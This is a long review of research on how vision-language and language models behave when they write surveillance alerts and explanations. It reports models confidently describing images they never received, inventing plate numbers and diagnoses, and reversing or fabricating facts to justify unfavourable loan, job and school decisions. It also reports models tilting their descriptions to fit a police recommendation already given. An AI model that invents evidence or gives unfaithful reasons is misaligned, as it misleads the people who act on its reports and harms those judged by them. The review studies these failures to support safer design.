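In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without any pictures to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They call a confident answer to such a question a mirage. All the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

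The answers could be very specific. When the researchers asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, "BYR 3342". It counted ninety-eight people in a crowd that didn't exist. GPT-5 identified a missing microscope slide as kidney tissue, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle.

GPT-5 also judged the answers by checking whether they mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. This could make the mirage rate too high, because an evasive answer with no visual detail could count as a mirage, or too low, because a hedged description of a non-existent picture didn't count. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a rate above 60%.

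Instructions strongly affected how often the models produced mirages. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most of them produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. In ordinary chat apps, the models detected the missing picture more often, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed this advantage. An alert system is closer to the conditions that produced more mirages, because it usually calls the model through a programming interface, with a fixed instruction that refers to an image, and no user is there to notice that the camera sent nothing.

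The invented content also tended to be alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five types of medical image, 200 times per type, without supplying an image. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total, and some, such as heart attacks and skin cancer, would need urgent treatment. Nobody in these studies tested whether models asked about a missing security clip describe intruders more often than empty corridors.

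### Why training allows it

A model learns by adjusting itself to give higher probability to the right answers in its training examples. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show that this process may give it little reason to use the picture. If L is the average training error, Q the question, V the image and A the answer, then

L(best model that ignores the image) − L(best model that uses it) = I(A; V | Q).

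The term on the right is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the right answer to "Is there a person in this picture?" is "yes" in 95% of the examples, and the picture always shows which answer is right. A model that ignores the picture and gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average error only 0.29 bits above the minimum. If the answers were evenly split, a model that ignores the picture would be at least 1 bit above the minimum. Across the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues tested, seeing the picture raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

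The training examples contained no blank or mismatched pictures, so they didn't establish how a model should respond to one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if it were averaging over the pictures that usually come with such a question. People tend to collect pictures that show something noteworthy, which would explain why the model tends to report disease. The averaging is an assumption, but the missing examples do seem to matter, since adding them to the training greatly reduced the errors.

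Sending the wrong picture has much the same effect as sending none. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, a mix of matching, mismatched and blank pictures. The models wrongly answered 57.3% to 75.0% of all the items. Mismatched and blank pictures made up three quarters of the items, so the models went wrong on 76% to 100% of those. Ahmed and colleagues used a more lenient rule, which didn't count an answer as an error if it pointed out the problem or described the picture the model had actually received. The models they tested still went wrong on 45% to 88% of such pictures before any extra training.

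### Can anyone tell from inside the model?

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the picture. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six standard tests when the pictures were missing. A small text-only model they trained on questions about chest X-rays scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average, without access to the X-rays. A vendor that measures only how often its alerts are right could miss that its model writes them mostly from learned patterns instead of the picture. Comparing what the model writes with and without the picture would be a better check.

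Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this behaviour in the numbers a model calculates while it works. They asked the model each question with and without its picture. They labelled the answer given with the picture mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and not mirage-like if the model had said it couldn't answer without the picture. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the internal numbers. To keep the probes from relying on the topic, they paired differently worded versions of the same question about the same picture that had produced opposite labels.

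| What the classifier used | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-32B-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the response only | 65% | 52% |
| Internal numbers, with the picture | 72% | 61% |
| Change in internal numbers when the picture is added | 92% | 77% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The internal numbers contain some trace of the behaviour, but the signal from a single run with the picture is weak, especially in the larger model. The last row, which compares runs with and without the picture, looks much better, partly because the labels also came from comparing those runs. The labels are uncertain too, because a model that examined the picture carefully and found exactly what it would have guessed without it still counts as mirage-like.

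Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that in some cases the model may answer from the wording of the question alone, and in others it may form something like an internal picture that didn't come from a camera. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't alter the model's internal numbers to see whether its answers changed. Their method also requires access to these numbers, which a company that rents a model through a programming interface usually doesn't have.

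### Dark, distant and blurred footage

In poor footage, the most important failure is choosing one reading of an ambiguous image, because darkness, distance and blur make images ambiguous. When a frame is almost black, the model has little more information than if the image were missing. Adding objects to clear images is a bigger concern for daytime notifications, where the reader has no reason to blame the camera.

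Darkness may reduce a model's accuracy more than blur does. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on naming the dish in 100 food photos, with four options each, and degraded the photos in six ways. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 93% with strong blur and to 95% with heavy compression. When the photos were cut to 15% brightness and noise was added, it fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the model's stated confidence stayed at about 87%. The accuracy of the other model, SmolVLM, fell from 97% to 42% in the same dark, noisy conditions.

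The experiment was small, and the models had to pick one of the four options, with no way to decline. Its results for blur are probably too optimistic for security cameras. A dish fills most of its photo and stays recognisable when its edges soften, but an object held by a distant person may disappear. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) found that accuracy held up fairly well under moderate blur but broke down under heavy blur or when the model saw only a small part of the image.

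In the same study, blur and misleading text from documents added to the question did more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. An alert system creates a similar combination when it sends its model a blurred frame along with a detector's wrong label.

Models can predict these limits only in general terms. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) showed models sample questions with degraded pictures and asked how many of 100 similar questions they would get right. Of 25 open models, 24 predicted lower accuracy under blur and 23 did when something covered part of the image, but they were poor at judging how much lower. In nearly every case, the average drop of the other models was a better guide than the model's own prediction. Most models also failed to predict any difficulty with crowded scenes, with 22 of 27 expecting almost the same accuracy for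 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. An operator would therefore learn more by testing a model on degraded footage than by asking it how well it would perform. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of the image before the model receives it.

### From test questions to alerts

None of these experiments tested a working alert system. Most used questions that name an object or assume that something is visible, while an alert model may just be asked to describe the scene. The question format doesn't seem to fully explain the results, because Lan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with open descriptions. As they degraded the images, the models invented somewhat more objects and mentioned somewhat fewer real ones, but the descriptions became drastically worse only when the image was gone. Researchers have also tested models on surveillance video, though less often.

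Some of these error rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers chose pictures and questions to provoke mistakes. But real guns are so rare that a model that invented a weapon in just one of every 10,000 pictures would still produce more false reports than true ones. A test with 2,000 pictures would probably not contain a single such error.

The stronger models released since the studies of missing pictures may also behave differently. The Qwen3 results suggest that some errors become rarer, but Asadi and colleagues found that the newest versions of some models produced more mirages than older ones.

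A product can also catch some bad inputs before the model writes anything. Miah and colleagues built a check that compares the question with the picture and looks for blank frames. On its own, the comparison wrongly let through 7.5% of all items, compared with at least 57.3% without a check. The extra processing took about 6% as long as the model itself. But the comparison sorted only 83.5% of the items correctly, so it would also hold back some genuine alerts.

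Blank frames are relatively easy to handle. After Ahmed and colleagues retrained their models, most of the remaining errors involved a real picture of the right kind that wasn't the one the question was about. In an alert system, that could be a clear frame from the wrong camera, or from the right camera an hour earlier.

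## What does a language model add when it writes up a detection?

Some alert systems avoid the problem of invented pictures by giving the language model only the detector's output, as text. Researchers can then compare the model's message with that output to measure what the model added.

The closest measurements come from studies of lending, employment and education. In these studies, a program predicts, for example, that someone will default on a loan, and a language model explains the prediction in prose. As with an alert, the language model starts writing after a decision has already been made against someone.

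### Explaining a decision after the fact

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained programs on four public datasets to predict bad credit risk, employees leaving their jobs, students failing a school year and law students failing the bar exam. From each dataset they picked 100 people whose prediction led to an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan or compulsory remedial classes. Five language models then explained each decision to the person concerned.

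The prompt contained the person's profile, the predicted probability, the decision threshold and the three facts that had influenced the prediction most. A method called SHAP gave each of these facts a number, whose sign showed whether the fact had pushed the prediction towards or away from the bad outcome. A language model from a company that had supplied none of the other five extracted the claims from each explanation for comparison with the prompt. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

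Four of the models copied the predicted probability correctly every time. The fifth, Ministral 14B, copied it correctly in 90.5% of its explanations for employees and in all of its other explanations. The models were worse at explaining where the number came from.

| Model | Facts about the person correct | Direction of influence correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
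| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the errors in direction, the model presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. The two small models did this with more than half of the favourable facts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%.

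Some of these errors followed common expectations about the subject. For employees, one to five years of experience was favourable in every case, but 37 of GPT-4o mini's 39 explanations reversed this, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

Other errors seem to come from having to justify the decision. The school program assigned remedial classes at a predicted failure risk of only 10%, so for a third of the students all three main facts pointed towards passing. A good explanation could have mentioned the low threshold, but Ministral 14B and Mistral Large presented favourable facts as risks. Students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts themselves. Employees who had received outside job offers read that they "have had limited external offers", and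 that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

The models also used information that was not used in the prediction. The prompt stated that the school program did not take students' health into account, but GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its explanations to students whose health was poor. In nearly half of those cases, it claimed that health affected the outcome.

For the car-park detection, a text-only model might receive the label "handgun", the score 0.62, the time and the fact that the person has been standing still for a minute. It would probably copy the score correctly, so a reader who checked only the number would find no mistake. But it could also write that the person is "loitering after dark", which presents two neutral facts as grounds for suspicion.

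Van den Bulck and colleagues studied only unfavourable decisions, so their results can't show whether models would distort facts as readily when explaining favourable ones. If they would, the problem is a tendency to support any verdict, and a model told that a scene is safe might explain away a real gun. The two most expensive models made few errors, which suggests that a better model would prevent many of them. But organisations, including camera operators, have a reason to choose small models, which can run on their own computers and so keep personal data away from outside companies.

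### A loan refusal with the wrong reasons

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined a single explanation more closely. Their program predicted a 94% chance of default for a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 a year, rented a home and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business. They gave Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the four facts that most influenced the prediction and told it whether each one raised or lowered the predicted risk.

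Phi-2 attributed the high risk to the borrower's "age, income, and home ownership status", and added that the purpose of the loan, a venture, increased it. According to the figures behind the prediction, only home ownership of these four factors had raised the risk, and the other three had lowered it. The explanation omitted the size of the loan, which had almost three times as much influence as the next factor and was the most obvious cause for concern.

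The researchers suspect that Phi-2 fell back on general beliefs about credit, such as that venture loans are risky. Their instructions may have made this worse by requiring at least three named factors, which encourages a model to find more reasons, and by prohibiting numbers, which removes the probability from the text. The text gave only the word "high", based on a predictor that had failed the researchers' own calibration test.

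Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that one explanation from one small model can't establish an error rate. But it does show that a common precaution, setting the model to always choose the most likely next word, isn't enough to prevent wrong reasons. They used this setting, which makes the output repeatable, so this borrower would get the same wrong reasons on every run.

### A case where the text followed the evidence

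A chemistry study is more encouraging. In *DISSOLVR*, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) built a program that predicts how well a substance dissolves, and had a language model explain its predictions in six stages. The model first describes the molecules, then interprets the facts that influenced the prediction, and receives the predicted value only in the third stage. The researchers chose this order so that the predicted value would not influence how the model interpreted the evidence. A later stage checks the draft against the data.

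To test whether the explanations depended on the evidence, the researchers ran the same prompts with the trained program and with a copy whose internal settings were random. A language model that relied on general chemical knowledge would have written much the same explanation for both. Another model rated the agreement between the two explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The average over 30 samples was 1.83, so the explanations changed a great deal when the evidence changed.

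The explanations could still have contained wrong claims, because the test compared them with each other and didn't check each sentence against the data. The two programs also made different predictions, which would have changed the conclusions even if the language model had used nothing else. The model wrote explanations even for a program that had learned nothing about chemistry, and by analogy, a model that faithfully writes up whatever it receives will also write up a false detection.

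On average, 22 chemists rated the explanations 3.75 out of 5. When they tried to pick the right solubility range themselves, they succeeded 17.9% of the time, slightly less than the 20% expected from guessing. They could judge whether an explanation was good chemistry, but had little basis for judging whether the prediction was right. Even so, reading the explanation increased their agreement with the prediction in 23.6% of cases and reduced it in 10.3%.

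The chemistry result is compatible with the other two, since an explanation can follow most of its evidence and still reverse one important fact. It may also have helped that the chemistry study held back the conclusion at first, while the other two included it in the prompt from the start. None of the three studies compared the two orders directly.

### When the model has to spot the danger itself

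When a language model judges surveillance video for itself, its usual error is to lean towards a harmless interpretation, although the explanations above could suggest that models lean towards bad news.

In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) cut two collections of surveillance video, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one to three seconds. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a fast and inexpensive model, to answer 1 if a clip showed anything abnormal and 0 if it didn't. A clip counted as abnormal if at least one of its frames did. They tried 13 versions of the instructions, one written by a person and the rest by other AI models. They tried each version with and without a list of the kinds of event the collection's makers had labelled abnormal, such as fighting or theft.

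They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a high score by raising very few alarms and being right about them. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 4.46%, for example, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.0446 ÷ 1.0446, or about 0.09.

That was the actual result for one version of the instructions on three-second clips from ShanghaiTech. Adding the list of events raised F1 to 0.64, the best score in the test. The table shows this case and two others.

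| Footage and instructions | List of events | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, version with the best score | No | 100% | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| | Yes | 81.2% | 53.3% | 0.64 |
| ShanghaiTech, best version without a list | No | 82.4% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| | Yes | 80.8% | 47.9% | 0.60 |
| CHAD, version with the best score | No | 92.9% | 2.1% | 0.04 |
| | Yes | 90.2% | 33.6% | 0.48 |

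The model labeled almost everything normal without the list, and adding it helped the model find far more of the abnormal clips, though it still missed about half of them at best. The list didn't always help. With the instructions written by a person, it lowered F1 on three-second CHAD clips from 0.14 to 0.12. Longer instructions were often worse than medium ones, and CHAD's sharper video did not produce better scores.

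The loss of precision matters more than the F1 score suggests. In the first case in the table, for every 100 abnormal clips, the model with the list flagged 53 and raised about 12 false alarms. If the ratio of normal to abnormal clips were 100 times higher, the same error rates would produce about 1,240 false alarms for those 53 correct alerts, and precision would fall from 81% to 4%.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the model could see the events but lacked the confidence to report them. The list may instead have told the model what counted as abnormal. The basic instructions defined an abnormal event only in general terms, such as "unexpected" or "unsafe", and the researchers note that running may be normal in a park and suspicious in a restricted area. A version that listed the wrong events could have helped separate these explanations, but they didn't include one.

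Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, call the same tendency a "normality bias". They suggest that models understate what crime footage shows because their training data is mostly safe, ordinary scenes. In their system, one model answers questions about a video, a second generates the questions and a third directs the inquiry. The inquiry ends with a fixed set of questions about crime.

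On a standard set of often blurry crime videos, this raised F1 from 0.40 to 0.52 for telling abnormal videos from normal ones. The crime questions may have contributed little to that gain, because an existing step-by-step reasoning method without them also reached 0.52. On clearer videos, the plain model scored 0.79 and the full system reached up to 0.89. Picture quality therefore seems to have mattered more than the crime questions, although the two sets contained partly different videos. The researchers didn't report false-alarm rates, which an operator would need before setting a model to flag videos as abnormal more readily.

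### False alarms about fights

Models don't always err towards normality. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, had four small models describe videos. A separate program then chose the label that best fitted each description. This setup is closer to an alert system than one where the model answers 1 or 0, because the decision depends on the description.

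On real-world videos of either fights or normal activity, the four systems were right 82% to 86% of the time. Their false-positive rates ranged from 8.5% to 24.5%. Either half of the system could have caused these errors, since the second program might have chosen "fighting" in response to a harmless phrase such as "two men grab each other".

Blurring people's faces for privacy made all four systems report violence more often when there was none, with one system's false-positive rate rising from 20.5% to 31%. On the blurry crime videos, by contrast, the more common failure was missing the crime. In a separate test on crime videos, adding worked examples to the instructions improved average accuracy but also tended to increase false positives.

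### Should the police be called?

An older study shows how much the question can matter. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) used 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring home cameras had shared publicly. They gave frames from each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and asked in separate prompts "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?" Both prompts described the scene as "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". Each model answered each question three times per video.

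People hired to label the videos found that 39% showed an attempted or completed theft or break-in. The last two columns of the table show how often the models recommended calling the police.

| Model | Said a crime was happening | Police, when people saw no crime | Police, when people saw a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, excluding refusals | 0.5% | 11.9% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 38.5% | 57.9% |
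| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 43.0% | 46.6% |

GPT-4 refused to answer the question about calling the police about 80% of the time, so its figures come from a minority of the videos. Claude recommended calling the police almost as often when people saw no crime as when they did. When a model recommended calling the police, its other answer had nearly always been that there was no crime or that it couldn't tell.

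A recommendation to call the police may be reasonable even when no crime is visible, for example if someone tries several doors and leaves. But in one example, GPT-4's description of the same person changed with the question. When asked about a crime, it wrote that the person was "simply standing near the door" and reading some papers, but when asked about the police, it wrote that the person was "suspiciously lingering around the entrance" and checking what looked like someone else's mail. The people who labelled the video saw a visitor waiting for a resident to respond.

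GPT-4 was instructed to answer "yes" or "no" before giving a reason, so it had already written "Yes" when it began to describe the visitor. This resembles the explanations of loan and school decisions, except that here GPT-4 made the decision itself.

With other factors held constant, the models were also 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police for night-time videos, depending on the model. GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in areas with more white residents, again with other factors held constant, although the prompts didn't mention the area. The person's skin tone did not make either model more likely to recommend it. Jain and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with AI-generated crime scenes, in which captions of Black men were more likely to mention violence and weapons that weren't there.

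These rates shouldn't be applied to a current product, because the models are now several generations old and people had chosen to post the videos, mostly out of concern about crime and safety. A later study, *Mind the Gap*, suggests that the wording of the question still matters, though it used 1,296 written scenarios about reporting wrongdoing rather than video. The models' answers favored reporting the wrongdoer more when the question asked what they would do themselves than when it asked them to predict what a person would do.

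### Too calm or too alarmed?

The Ring study found both tendencies in the same models and the same videos. The models rarely said that a crime was happening, even when people saw one, but they readily recommended calling the police. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend heavily on the model's task.

A model that has to decide whether anything abnormal is happening will probably miss real events. This is a serious risk for a company that uses one to double-check its gun detector, because the model could dismiss a real weapon. A model that has to justify an alarm or recommend an action is more likely to overstate the danger. Writing alert text is closer to this second task, since the system requests a message only after a detection has passed the threshold. The evidence that models exaggerate in alerts is still indirect, because the video tests mostly graded labels and yes-or-no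 answers, and the studies that checked prose claim by claim were about loans, jobs and exams.

### When the prompt already mentions a weapon

Many systems could combine the two tasks by sending the model a frame along with the words "possible weapon detected". This would probably push the description towards a threat, because the words make "gun" a more likely continuation when the object is unclear and give the model a conclusion to support.

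But naming a danger in a model's instructions can also make the model deny it. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) describes a system in which several AI models examine clips from films, news and the web. The first instructions told the model describing the pictures to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if it saw them. The model ended 91% of its descriptions by denying that any of these were visible, sometimes right after mentioning a gun. With neutral instructions, only 6% of the descriptions contained a denial of any kind.

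Such a sentence would be dangerous in an alert because a guard would take it as the result of a check. It also caused trouble inside the system, where software compared the models' reports and recorded 11,188 contradictions. After the instructions changed, 16 remained.

The definition of a category can matter as much as its name. In the same project, a model that labelled speech marked 715 lines as threats when the definition included giving orders. Many of those lines were ordinary commands in film dialogue. When the researchers limited the definition to threats of violence, the number fell to 129.

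No published experiment seems to have compared how a model describes the same surveillance frames when it is and isn't told "possible weapon detected". *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) uses a similar method for everyday pictures. It has a language model write questions that assume an absent object is there. For example, a question might ask the colour of the umbrella when nobody has one. *FairLens* (2026), a test of fairness in vision-language models, includes both "Does this person look like a threat in this image?" and a request to explain why someone might "mistakenly perceive this person as threatening". Neither paper's prompts reproduce a detector's report, which mentions a weapon as a possibility and comes from a source the model may treat as reliable.

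A direct test would need frames with real guns as well as frames with phones and empty hands. If every frame were harmless, a prompt that made the model always report that there was no weapon would get a perfect score.

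## Why do reports gain certainty and detail as they are passed on?

People made uncertain reports sound more certain long before language models began writing reports. A well-documented case is the emergency call that preceded the arrest of Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Black Harvard professor, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 16 July 2009. Gates had come home from a trip, found his front door jammed, and forced it open with a driver's help. A passer-by called the police. Sergeant James Crowley arrived, argued with Gates, and arrested him for "loud and tumultuous behavior" within six minutes.

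### What the caller said and what the officer heard

For *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public*, Gillooly (2020) transcribed the recordings of the call and the radio traffic. Gillooly, who has worked as a call-taker, divides the job into extracting information from the caller, interpreting it, and classifying the incident.

The call-taker first asked exactly what had happened. The caller replied, "I don't know what's happening", and said that an older woman had noticed two men trying to get into a house. The men had broken the screen door and were now inside. The caller had also seen two suitcases and wasn't sure whether the men lived there.

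The call-taker's next questions show that he interpreted this as a possible break-in. He asked whether the men might have been breaking in, and the caller had "no idea". He asked whether they had kicked the door in, and the caller said they had pushed it. He asked what the suitcases had to do with anything, apparently missing that people with luggage may just be coming home. Then he asked which apartment the men "broke into", although the caller had never agreed that there was a break-in. The caller suggested again that they might live there and have had trouble with their key.

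The classification step had no way to record that doubt. The dispatch software requires an incident type, and each type has a priority. Gillooly lists three types that could have fitted: breaking and entering, a suspicious circumstance, and helping a citizen. The call-taker chose the most serious one, and the dispatcher radioed a shortened version.

| What the caller said | What the officer heard |
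|---|---|
| Didn't know what was happening | "possible B and E in progress" (breaking and entering) |
| "two gentlemen" | "Two SPs" (suspects) |
| The men "kinda had to barge in" | They "barged their way into" the home |
| They had suitcases and might live there | "They have suitcases" |
| They might have had trouble with their key | Nothing |

The radio message kept the word "possible" but dropped the innocent explanation, and without it the suitcases could easily suggest burglars carrying away stolen goods. Checking an alert for words like "possible" would not catch this kind of error. The first message also left out who had called. Crowley asked the dispatcher to have the caller come to the front door, and only then learned that the caller was a witness who didn't live in the house.

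Crowley drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there. Gillooly argues that the message led Crowley to expect a serious crime, but accepts that nobody can know whether a more cautious message would have prevented the arrest. Gillooly thinks racial profiling may also have contributed, though it doesn't explain why the dispatcher sent Crowley. The call-taker also had some reason for concern, because two men had forced a door. This is a single call, which Gillooly chose partly because its fame made the recordings available. Gillooly has also studied call-takers statistically.

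Callers can also escalate reports. Rock's study of calls to a British non-emergency police number, *‘Apparently the chap is a bit of a rogue’*, found that callers justified their calls by connecting what they reported to increasingly serious types of crime. The Cambridge caller instead resisted each escalation.

### Preparing for the worst case

Gillooly explains the call-taker's choice by "minimax" reasoning, choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Muir's 1977 study found this kind of thinking among police officers, who distinguished between "being wrong and being disastrously wrong". Call-takers learn in training that sending too many officers is merely wrong, while sending too few could be disastrous and could get them disciplined or sued.

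The minimax rule does not depend on how likely the disaster is. In an invented example, a large police response to an innocent event adds 5 units of harm, a small response to a real burglary adds 100, and the right response adds none. A call-taker who follows the rule always sends the large response, because its worst outcome is 5 units of harm, compared with 100 for the small one. A call-taker who wants the lowest average harm would compare 5(1 − p) with 100p, where p is the probability of a burglary, and send the large response only if p is above 5/105, or about 4.8%.

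The two rules disagree only about improbable events, but automated detectors report many of those. Alerts from the hypothetical gun detector, which were right 0.9% of the time, would fall well below this cut-off. A missed gun could do far more than 20 times as much harm as a needless response, which would lower the cut-off and might still justify a large response. But minimax no longer leads to a clear choice when the response itself could be disastrous, for example if armed officers shoot an unarmed person.

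Gillooly cites older studies in which officers at some centres downgraded 20% to 40% of crime calls after reaching the scene. Officers may have downgraded some calls just because the trouble had ended by then, so these figures don't measure exaggeration directly.

### Why every added detail is a risk

Minimax reasoning may explain why a report moves into a more serious category. Added details are a separate problem, and a basic law of probability applies to them. The conjunction rule states that two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone:

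P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The probability that everything in a report is true is the probability of the first detail multiplied by the probability of each further detail, given the ones before it. For example, an alert might read, "A man in a black hoodie is holding a handgun in his right hand and walking towards the entrance." It contains five details: the man, the hoodie, the handgun, the hand and the direction. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that the whole alert is true falls from 90% with one detail to 59% with all five.

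The rule applies to the report as a whole, so mentioning a hoodie doesn't make the gun itself less likely. But an officer who searches for a man in a black hoodie is relying on more of the report than the gun. Real observations can also make the main event more likely. For example, a camera clearly showing the man aiming is evidence for a gun. But if a model wrote "aiming" because the word often follows "gun", the detail adds another way for the report to be wrong without adding evidence.

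Including details is still reasonable, because a report that takes no risk of being wrong is useless. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) suggests that a helpful speaker weighs how informative a statement would be against how likely it is to be true. For something moving in the dark, "dog" may be a sensible choice, while "beagle" is rash and "animal" too cautious. A similar choice for the car-park camera might be between "object", "possible handgun" and "black semi-automatic pistol".

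### When the longer story seems more likely

Tversky and Kahneman showed that people often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known test, 142 students read about Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and had been deeply concerned with social justice. The students chose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

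Another of their tests is closer to an alert that states an intention. Students read about a businessman, Mr. P., who had a smuggling conviction and was under police investigation, and ranked four possible findings by probability. For half of the students, one finding was that he had killed an employee. For the rest, it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Of the students given no motive, 23% ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% of those given the motive. The motive excluded killings for any other reason, yet it made the killing seem more likely. Adding "looking for students" to an alert about a man with an unclear object in his hand could likewise make him seem more likely to be a threat.

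Experts made similar errors. At a conference in 1982, one group of forecasters put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension at 0.47%, over three times as high. Each forecaster saw only one version, as responders normally do, so nobody could compare the two and notice the contradiction.

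The main reply is that many participants weren't answering a question about mathematical probability. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999), 18 students in Munich solved the Linda problem and then explained the word "probability" as if to someone who didn't know it. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical. The rest included "possibility" and "conceivability". If the question is which description of Linda is more plausible, choosing the feminist bank teller isn't an error.

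Changing the task greatly reduced the effect. When students first rated how typical a bank teller Linda was, which gave them a use for the description, the share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%. In another experiment, 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists or both, and none broke the rule. Part of this improvement came from asking for estimates instead of rankings. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that errors on a question about heart attacks fell from 65% when people estimated percentages to 25% when they estimated counts out of 100 men.

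Wording can't explain everything, though. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's games, the question didn't use the word "probability". Students bet on which sequence of colours would appear when a die with four green faces and two red ones was rolled 20 times. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% of those playing for real money bet on it.

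The dispute matters less for alerts than it might seem, because a guard reading one has no reason to think about sets of women or men and is more likely to ask whether it sounds credible. Credibility is close to the everyday meaning that Hertwig and Gigerenzer describe, and a well-chosen detail can make an alert seem more credible even to a guard who understands probability perfectly. Detail may also be a reasonable sign that a human witness had a good view, but it is a much poorer sign with a language model, which can produce a full licence plate number for a photo it never received. None of these experiments used alerts or emergency workers, so we don't know how strongly the effect applies to them.

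### What people keep when they retell a risk

Experiments on retelling complicate the idea that reports gain detail. Most details disappear, and a few new ones take their place.

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes an experiment in which 15 chains of up to ten people talked about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. The first person in each chain read media articles about its benefits and harms and then discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. In a typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People in the chain added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end.

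The alarm lasted better than the facts. Positive statements about triclosan disappeared faster than negative ones, so the negative share grew. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though the relationship was fairly weak (a correlation of 0.25). The message also changed the listener's opinion. The researchers describe this as

new opinion = old opinion + s × (message − old opinion),

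where opinions run from 0 (no risk) to 1 (high risk), "message" is the negative share of what the person heard, and s is about 0.45. Someone at 0.5 who hears a message that is 80% negative would move to about 0.64, and might then pass on a more negative version.

The formula has no built-in bias towards alarm. In simulations, the message drifted towards whatever the group already believed, and with a neutral group it could end up at either extreme. Participants in the experiment were fairly worried on average at the start. Staff who have seen hundreds of false gun alerts might instead drift towards dismissing new ones.

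*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) compared a frightening topic, nuclear power, with a milder one, food additives, in 14 chains of written messages. Messages became significantly more negative along the chain only for nuclear power. Jagiello and Hills also split each chain near the end and gave one branch the original balanced articles again. At that point, 20% of statements in this branch were distorted, compared with 61% in the other, but the messages about nuclear power were still significantly more negative than at the start. This suggests that correcting the facts doesn't automatically restore the balance, although with only seven chains per topic, the study could have missed a modest improvement. People who knew more about the topic beforehand passed on less negative messages, which is some support for having trained reviewers.

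In other experiments, people passed on more reassurance than alarm. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, people in a simulated emergency could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals. Safe signals spread faster, including false ones sent when a disaster was coming. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, but that warnings spread further in later rounds. These players chose between two signals instead of retelling a story, so the results don't directly contradict the chain experiments. They suggest that experience and the task affect whether people pass on fear or calm.

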